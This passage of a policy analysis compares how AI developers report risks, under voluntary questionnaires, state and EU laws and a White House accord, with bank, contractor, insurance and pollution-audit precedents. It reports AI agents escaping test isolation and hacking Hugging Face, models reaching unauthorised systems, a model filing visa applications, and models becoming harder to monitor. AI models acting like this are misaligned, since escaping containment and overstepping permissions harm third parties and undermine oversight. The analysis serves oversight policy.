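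The companies have a real argument, because a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the old pledge depended on the developer's own tests, and the new one is a much weaker safeguard because it also depends on decisions in rival companies and other countries. A supervisor who had recorded the earlier answer as "will pause" would need to know about the change, which might not appear in any of the three questionnaires until the next edition.

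*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some revisions had made commitments less specific or weaker. When a company publishes a new version without listing the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic keeps a public log of the goals in its safety roadmap. In March 2026 it finished an internal report on how long it keeps data, and promised that within six weeks it would publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it had decided against a new goal and was working on a major data-retention project instead. The log lets readers see when and why the company made this decision.

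The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a more serious case. Anthropic found that it had handled 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against requests for help with biological weapons were off. A setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself. It then used one of its models to search the affected conversations, and most of the transcripts flagged as high-risk came from Anthropic's own teams.

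Anthropic also conceded that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. But the missing log matters most for a questionnaire. Until somebody noticed the setting, an employee could in good faith have answered "yes" to questions about both filters and monitoring, and a supervisor who asked for the log of blocked requests would have received a file with nothing alarming in it. A better test would have been to send a harmless trial request through a contractor's account and see whether the filter blocked it.

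### What developers cannot measure

An honest answer can't reveal a risk that the developer has no way to observe. One reason a developer may miss a failure is that it is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, and its developer tests it in 1,000 conversations. The developer has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing the behaviour, and can then truthfully report that it tested for the behaviour and didn't find it. If the public has ten million conversations a day with the model, the behaviour will occur about a thousand times a day.

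More tests would solve that problem if the developer knew what to look for. Google told the OECD that its evaluations focus mainly on known risks, while red teaming also covers unknown ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most developers scored near zero on written commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

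Developers may also know little about what happens after release. Reporters pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said he did not know how Anthropic's system had been used, but maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a company that can't see how a customer used its model has to rely on the customer's word about who decided. Supervisors rely on the company's word in much the same way.

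Observing the model itself is getting harder as well. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, covers the main ways of overseeing a model: auditing it before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating when something goes wrong. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Models now solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and the institute believes that other methods can't yet fully replace reading it. A developer's monitoring programme could therefore catch less than it did last year, even if the developer runs it the same way and describes it in the same words.

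Even a long and careful self-assessment can claim more than its evidence supports. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks of its models, including a section arguing that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support its claim. The risk may still be low, but a supervisor who had only asked Anthropic to rate it would not have learned how weak the support was.

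Questionnaires could do more to reveal such gaps. In the first Hiroshima round, the OECD asked developers for the caveats on their risk metrics. OpenAI replied that some risks are hard to measure and that scores can go out of date as a model changes. Google's answer described its benchmarks and its rewards for reporting bugs but gave no caveats. By contrast, the banks' retired cybersecurity tool counted not knowing about outdated systems as high risk.

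A supervisor could apply the same rule to AI and ask, "How common would this behaviour have to be for your tests to have a 95% chance of finding it?" For 1,000 test conversations, the answer is about three in every 1,000. A developer whose tests found nothing could therefore still be missing up to about 30,000 cases a day if its model handles ten million conversations daily. The true number could be even higher if the test conversations don't resemble real ones, if the model behaves differently in tests, or if whoever grades the tests fails to recognise the behaviour.

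## Reports that AI developers must make by law or have agreed to have audited

A frontier developer that gives vague answers to a voluntary questionnaire risks little more than a poor grade. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report some of the same information, and a false statement can cost them money. California's law and the EU's rules are in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors.

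### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them.

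Other reports go privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. That is more than OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about internal use. Developers of any size must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

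The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement makes the law stricter than the best-of-knowledge wording that Travelers accepted, because a developer that never checked whether its statement was true would have trouble showing that it was reasonable.

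The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. But the Office of Emergency Services has no examiners to test what developers tell it, so a false summary would probably be discovered only through an incident or an employee's disclosure.

### New York gives the job to a financial supervisor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally less like California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, requires the same frameworks and model reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More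 Closely with California*.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't delay its report by keeping an investigation open. It can still avoid learning of an incident by monitoring its models poorly, as Anthropic did by accident when it switched off the log of its contractors' chats.

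The report can be brief. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. An official can use this information to start asking questions, but can hardly judge from it whether the developer has fixed the cause.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that makes a false statement or fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Smaller frontier developers, which could include a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few sales, must also report incidents, but the RAISE Act doesn't fine them for failing to do so. Members of the public can report incidents to the state,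 but the Act doesn't let them sue over violations.

The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). They must renew the statement every two years and whenever the model changes owner, and they must pay a share of DIGIT's costs.

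This resembles how a financial supervisor licenses firms, but according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the disclosure statement mainly covers the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, ownership. A developer can complete the statement without revealing anything about a model's risks.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows DIGIT to write rules and consider further reporting requirements, including information from after an incident. DIGIT could probably use this power to create a compulsory questionnaire with fixed questions, such as how long a developer took to shut down a model in its last test.

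So far, New York has announced registration, disclosure statements and incident reports. It does not seem to have announced on-site examinations of AI developers, file samples or a signed annual certificate, though DFS has experience with all three. Its cybersecurity regulation gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report serious incidents and requires their executives to certify each year whether the company complied. DFS examiners also visit the firms. If DIGIT adopted only the 72-hour deadline, it would receive incident reports without the means to check them.

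This may depend on staffing. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September, and raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's separate AI enforcement unit was still hiring in November. Developers' fees should help with the budget, but few people can both examine a company and understand a frontier model, and the companies they would examine can pay them more.

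Another advantage DFS has is that it supervises many of the developers' customers. The department has told banks and insurers that powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If a developer reported no incidents in a year when three New York banks reported trouble with its payments agent, DFS would have both accounts, though the staff who received them would need to compare them.

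Outsiders won't be able to read the incident reports, which are exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Starting in 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending the confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that have no reporting law of their own, but researchers still couldn't read the reports.

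Federal opposition could disrupt both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But New York was still preparing to enforce its Act on schedule in November 2026, and neither EconoTimes nor Bot Mutiny mentions a federal suit against it. The Act leaves room for a compromise. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it lets DIGIT approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

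### The EU can test the model itself

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, but it must meet the duties whether or not it signs the code. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

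A developer that follows this chapter sends its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Before it puts a model on the market, it also sends the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It has independent outside evaluators test the model too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

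The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A supervisor can therefore follow an incident from the first report to its resolution, whereas the American laws require only the first report.

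The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

| | California | New York | EU |
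|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, within DFS | AI Office |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can check | Attorney general, through enforcement | Attorney general, through enforcement; DIGIT can require more reports | AI Office, including by testing the model |
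| Largest penalty for false information | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and a 3% fine, or $600 million, equals about 11 days. Bad publicity may deter a company more than either fine, but only if the public finds out, and the American incident reports are confidential.

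### An incident that might not count

The American definitions of an incident are narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a group of AI agents, most of them instances of an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks with the usual safeguards switched off. According to Narayan, the agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

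This is close to what the laws' supporters feared, yet OpenAI might not have had to report it under either state's law. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or a realised catastrophe, which excludes a break-in that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion. California also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether this incident met those conditions. In the EU, a serious cybersecurity breach can qualify without injuring anyone, so OpenAI would have found it harder to avoid reporting this one.

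OpenAI disclosed the episode. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they should not have, including four cases at Anthropic. A supervisor who relied only on mandatory reports could easily have missed all of them.

A better definition for finding such problems would include near misses, such as any case in which a model leaves its test environment. That would produce more reports, many of them trivial. But harmless escapes are much more common than deaths, so a supervisor would have some chance of seeing a pattern before anyone was hurt.

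### The survey the Commerce Department never made compulsory

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a quarterly survey of frontier AI developers that was closer to the questionnaires bank supervisors use. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would have run the survey under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

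A company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to notify the bureau. The bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have covered the company's training plans, its physical and digital security, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests.

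Officials could have learned of a model before it existed by asking companies about their plans, while a California or New York incident report arrives after something has gone wrong. Follow-up questions would also have made it harder for companies to satisfy officials with a polished paragraph. However, the bureau would still have relied mostly on what companies wrote, and the proposal did not provide for examiners to visit and test the answers.

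The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and it never became a final rule. The bureau ran a pilot survey earlier in 2024, but the answers are not public, so there is no public evidence of how frankly developers would have answered the regular survey.

### The White House accord and its auditors

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements.

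Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" would check it again (accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

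The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" for a board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

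Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired in December could also spend its first month without the minimum standards it is supposed to check against, and the board committee could hold its first meeting before it has an audit to read.

Each company chooses its own auditor and, since the commitment is to hire one, presumably pays the bill. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but under detailed rules on independence and with a regulator watching the audit firms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain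 from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. (The next section covers experimental evidence on what happens when someone else pays the auditor.)

The accord doesn't specify what the auditors may see, either. A company could give them its model, incident logs and time with its engineers, or only its written policies, and in both cases it could announce on 31 December that it had hired an auditor. Desai wants assessors to disclose what they examined and what they left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

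Even in a thorough audit under the accord, the auditor would check only whether controls are "operating as intended", and a control can work as intended and still be too weak. For example, if a developer intends to review one in a million conversations for signs of trouble, an auditor could confirm that it does so without finding out what happens in the rest.

The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to show them to the government or the public. MORSECORP took 11 months to correct its security score in a federal database. An AI developer has no such score to correct, so it could keep a bad audit private for much longer.

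A stronger version might combine an audit of a firm's internal controls with regular technical tests of its AI agents. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the AI assurance company AIUC now offer both together and repeat the tests every quarter. Retesting matters because a developer can change an agent's tools or permissions the day after an annual audit.

### Penalties or relief for companies that report

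Within six weeks, the task force went from threatening companies over incidents to recommending relief for those that report them. In October it told developers to report and fix rogue behaviour, after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" and inadequate repairs would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not specify a punishment.

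On 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. According to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), they argued that the old standards for taking action may be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

The argument for relief is that if a regulator would use a developer's report as the main evidence for punishing it, the developer's lawyers will want to keep the report short or decide that the event didn't have to be reported. Other developers may have the same flaw in their test environments and not find out. American aviation has used a similar bargain for decades. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but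 accidents and crimes don't qualify.

The case for penalizing developers that don't report a break-in is that reporting one brings embarrassment, difficult questions and perhaps lost customers. Relief from federal fines removes only some of the reasons to stay silent, so a company that thinks nobody will find out may still prefer to say nothing. Broad relief could also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents, especially if a company could release a poorly tested agent, report the damage and escape punishment for both the damage and the carelessness.

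There is little evidence on how large either effect is for AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents before the task force recommended relief, so fear of liability did not stop them entirely. But the argument depends on how many incidents companies kept quiet about, which nobody knows.

The aviation approach seems the better model, because it treats the incident separately from the honesty of the report. Regulators could limit penalties for an unintentional failure that a developer reports promptly and completely, but still penalize late reports, false statements and repeated carelessness. The task force's advice, as described so far, doesn't make these distinctions. It also can't bind the states. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to New York's attorney general, so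 a developer with federal relief could still have reason to worry about what it reports to the state.

Stan reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the task force, is to build a federal reporting system that gives early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If the system accepts near misses and shares the lessons among developers, it could reveal cases like OpenAI's that the state definitions may leave out.

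### What departing staff said

Two people who resigned from AI developers in the autumn of 2026 gave the kind of information that no law requires developers to report. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

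Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply could both be accurate, because a company can add controls while its staff feel unable to object to a release. Its safety report would describe the controls, which are easier to document, and readers couldn't tell how the staff felt. Robinson's job gives the criticism particular weight, although one former employee can't show how common the problem was.

The newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, speaking personally and not for the company, judged current models to be low-risk but put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. A developer could honestly write "low" in a report on its latest model while the person in charge of the relevant research held both views. California and New York require reports on particular models and incidents, and these have no obvious place for a judgement about where AI development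 as a whole is heading.

Staff who stay have some legal protection in California. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law doesn't give them the same protection if they talk to a journalist, and it may not cover engineers outside the safety teams.

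An examiner could get some of this information without waiting for a resignation. Bank examiners routinely interview staff. An examiner of AI developers could likewise speak separately to the people who drafted a safety report, including any who had since left, and ask what they had wanted to include and who removed it.

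## How the questions changed what firms did

Supervisors ask firms about risk partly to learn the answers and partly in the hope that being asked will make firms behave better. The seven cases differ in how much pressure firms felt to answer truthfully and how much anyone later learned about whether they had.

| Case | Who answers | Who checks | What a false answer costs | Evidence that answers were true | Evidence that they predicted harm |
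|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance regulators' AI form | Insurers | State examiners, in some states | Depends on state law | None public | None; the form has no field for incidents |
| Banks' retired cybersecurity tool | Bank managers | Nobody had to | Nothing set by the tool | None published | None published |
| Bank examinations | Banks | Examiners on site | Formal findings, lower ratings, enforcement | Poor: Italian inspections uncovered bad loans that banks had not reported | Mixed: Silicon Valley Bank had many open findings but satisfactory ratings until seven months before it failed |
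| Defence contractors' scores | Contractors | Government assessors, for some firms | A fraud settlement, $4.6 million for MORSECORP | Poor where outsiders looked | None published |
| Cyber insurance forms | Applicants | Insurers, usually after a claim | Loss of cover | Little; insurers rarely verify | Moderate: some answers went with fewer claims |
| Voluntary AI questionnaires | AI developers | Outside readers | A low grade or embarrassment | A few answers match public documents | None |
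| Legal reports and the White House accord | AI developers | The AI Office in the EU, prosecutors in two states, auditors the companies hire | Up to $1 million for a first violation in the states, more in the EU, no fine under the accord | Too early | Too early |

The cyber insurance forms are the only ones for which anyone has matched a large set of answers with later losses. When outsiders checked banks and contractors, most of the errors they found had made the firm look better than it was. Outsiders often check firms where they expect problems, but the Italian inspectors chose banks almost at random, so selective checking can't fully explain the pattern.

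### Benefits of being asked

Cyber insurance provides the clearest sign that questions can change what firms do. After insurers began turning away applicants that lacked basic controls, more firms adopted them, probably mostly because they feared losing cover. A supervisor that can't make a similar threat can expect less change. The European banks that supervisors reviewed without a visit improved for only two quarters.

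An inventory of AI models is probably the most dependable benefit, because an insurer can't give regulators the list they request without making one. Some insurers already had a list, and the NAIC (2026) lets them submit it in place of Exhibit A. Nobody has published how many others compiled their first list for the pilot. The available evidence is mostly lawyers' advice, such as Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, which urges insurers to "actively review their AI governance structures". Some presumably followed this advice, but it is weak evidence of what insurers did.

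Exhibit A could produce better evidence in its second year, because insurers report both how many AI systems they use and how many they introduced recently. If an insurer reports 12 systems one year and 20 the next, but reports introducing only three in between, it must have left out at least five the first time, unless it has changed what it counts. Regulators could add up these differences across a state to estimate how many systems insurers had overlooked.

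There is less evidence that the questions led firms to make someone responsible for AI. The NAIC asks which role maintains the insurer's AI programme, so an insurer where nobody does has to appoint someone or leave the answer blank. The closest evidence is the study of the Hiroshima questionnaire, which found that answering could help teams at well-organised companies coordinate, but those companies had volunteered. Even if a firm does appoint someone, that person may lack the authority to stop a release.

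Regulators also ask insurers how often their boards receive reports about AI. None of the seven cases links such reports to lower risk. Silicon Valley Bank could have truthfully said that it reported breaches of its risk limits to directors, but those reports seem to have gone no further than the board's risk committee.

The evidence is strongest that asking firms the same questions makes them easier to compare. The broker Marsh McLennan could estimate which controls were associated with fewer claims because its clients had answered the same questions. The insurance regulators want something similar, and PYMNTS describes their form as a common way to gather evidence that doesn't provide a certificate or rating. But the pilot's answers are harder to compare because states could change the questions and insurers could set their own thresholds.

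### Ways of answering to the form

Firms can satisfy a question without reducing the risk in several ways, and some are much better documented than others.

A firm can move a threshold so that the same risk no longer meets it. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar when it changed its deposit assumptions, which lowered its reported risk. An insurer that sets its own threshold for AI models could do the same, but no public record shows one doing so.

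Reclassifying is also well known in banking, where Italian banks moved many loans into the "non-performing" category only after inspectors arrived. Firms could also split one AI system into several smaller ones to avoid questions, though no one has yet documented this. Splitting would be easy, and sometimes innocent, because the boundaries of an AI system are unclear. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the insurance regulators in August that a system may now include the model, its prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. One insurer could honestly report its claims software as one system while another reported the same software as four.

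Staff may have followed a policy at first even if nobody follows it now. According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic described companies that try a tool with a few staff, let its use spread, and realise only later that the procedures around it were never updated to match. The written policy still describes the trial. This is one analyst's general observation, without a named insurer as an example.

The manufacturer that Travelers sued had claimed to use multi-factor login, but according to the insurer, this covered only its firewall. The manufacturer may have answered the literal wording of the question. The research firm IDC (2026) complains more broadly about the forms that companies send to software suppliers. It says that every supplier answers yes to questions such as "Do you encrypt data at rest?", and that the process "collects reassurance" but rarely evidence. IDC was promoting its own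 AI product at the time and based its account on conversations with clients, but the complaint fits the cyber insurance results, in which nearly every firm eventually claimed the basic controls.

A firm can also leave an old answer in place, as MORSECORP did after a consultant told it that its score was wrong. Answers about AI may go out of date faster than security scores. Imsirovic cited work by Britain's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England on tools that developers build for AI agents, which found that the number of servers that can execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. An insurer that truthfully wrote last spring that its agents only look up information could since have connected one to a payment system.

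The most detailed allegation of copied answers concerns Delve, a start-up that raised $32 million to automate compliance work. In *Delve*, DeepDelver, a group of anonymous former customers, accuses the company of using pre-filled templates and fabricated evidence, and of helping clients advertise security measures they never put in place. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group examined 494 SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls, and alleges that 493 were nearly identical. Such reports normally share some standard wording, so similarity alone doesn't prove fabrication. But if the allegation is true, many customers who asked for independent evidence received a template.

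Some firms very likely use AI to write their compliance answers, but no well-documented case had come to light by early December 2026. DeepDelver alleges that Delve advertised AI but that its product contained almost none, so Delve is not such a case. If AI drafting becomes common, narrative questions will probably lose the most value as evidence. A thin answer about model testing used to suggest that a firm did little testing, or at least that whoever filled in the form didn't know about it. A language model can write a full and fluent answer for a firm that does no testing.

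### When overstating pays

A firm that knows its answer is false can, in principle, work out whether giving it is worthwhile. Let *G* be the gain from overstating, *P* the penalty, and *p* the chance that someone finds out and the firm has to pay. On average, overstating pays when

*G* > *p* × *P*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / *P*.

If a false score wins a contractor $1 million in profit and the penalty is the $4.6 million MORSECORP paid, honesty is more profitable on average only when the chance of detection exceeds 1 / 4.6, or about 22%. If the firm also had to give back its gain, the threshold would be 1 / 5.6, or about 18%. Both thresholds are probably too low for a false score alone, because the Department of Justice settlement also covered MORSECORP's email host and its missing security plans.

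The real chance of detection looks much smaller than 22%. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth since the government began its campaign against cyber fraud in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Only three of the nine cases focused on contractors that knowingly failed to meet the NIST requirements. Three cases would amount to a 22% chance only if about 14 contractors nationwide had overstated their security. Whistleblowers file their complaints under seal, so other cases may have been in progress, but there would have to be a great many of them to raise the chance to 22%.

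The larger the penalty, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter a firm. The two largest settlements by April 2025 were $11 million each, and a penalty of that size would deter a $1 million gain if the chance of detection were above about 9%. California's maximum penalty for a false statement about AI risk is $1 million. A single penalty of that size can't deter a $1 million gain unless detection is certain, and a large developer could gain far more by keeping a major release on schedule.

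A firm that can fix the problem gains no more from lying than the fix would have cost. At the Small Business Administration's upper estimate of $594,000 for full compliance, the chance of being caught needed to deter lying falls from 22% to about 13%. Cheaper controls can therefore encourage honest answers, much as higher penalties do.

The model doesn't account for honest error. An office manager who forgets about an old server isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, so a larger fine helps only if it makes the manager look harder. The model also leaves out reputation. A contractor that customers regard as dishonest may lose more business than any settlement would cost, and executives may worry about their own careers.

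Competition can instead encourage firms to overstate their scores. If rivals do so and win contracts, an honest firm has more to gain by joining them. The US attorney in the MORSECORP case promised to ensure that "contractors who follow the rules are not at a competitive disadvantage".

An honest answer can also cost a firm money. If it would bring a $2 million fine for the underlying weakness, overstating saves the firm that $2 million on top of its $1 million gain, and the chance of detection needed to deter overstating rises from 22% to 65%. This supports part of the White House task force's case for limiting liability, as long as the penalty for hiding a problem stays the same.

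### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who paid a firm's auditor and how likely someone was to check the auditor's work (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though auditors needed technical qualifications, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, which was often less than it cost to take and test the samples. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator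 trusted the reports so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
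- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but 59% were above it in the back-checks. Auditors tended to report a figure just below the limit, where it would attract little attention. The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

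| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But auditors under the new system still reported far too many readings just inside the limit.

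The plants also became cleaner. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, because a few plants under the old system were very dirty.

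Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues found a likely explanation in the regulator's records. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Moderately dirty plants therefore had little new reason to spend money on cleaning up when reports became more accurate.

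The package cost about $1,300 per plant. The researchers tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300, but stress that this relies on strong assumptions. They can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised them separately. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors.

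The finding most relevant to AI is that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not make auditors honest while plants chose and paid them. The companies in the White House accord will also hire their own auditors. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would be harder for AI, because far fewer organisations can test a frontier model than the 42 audit firms that took part in Gujarat's first year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which would probably suit AI developers.

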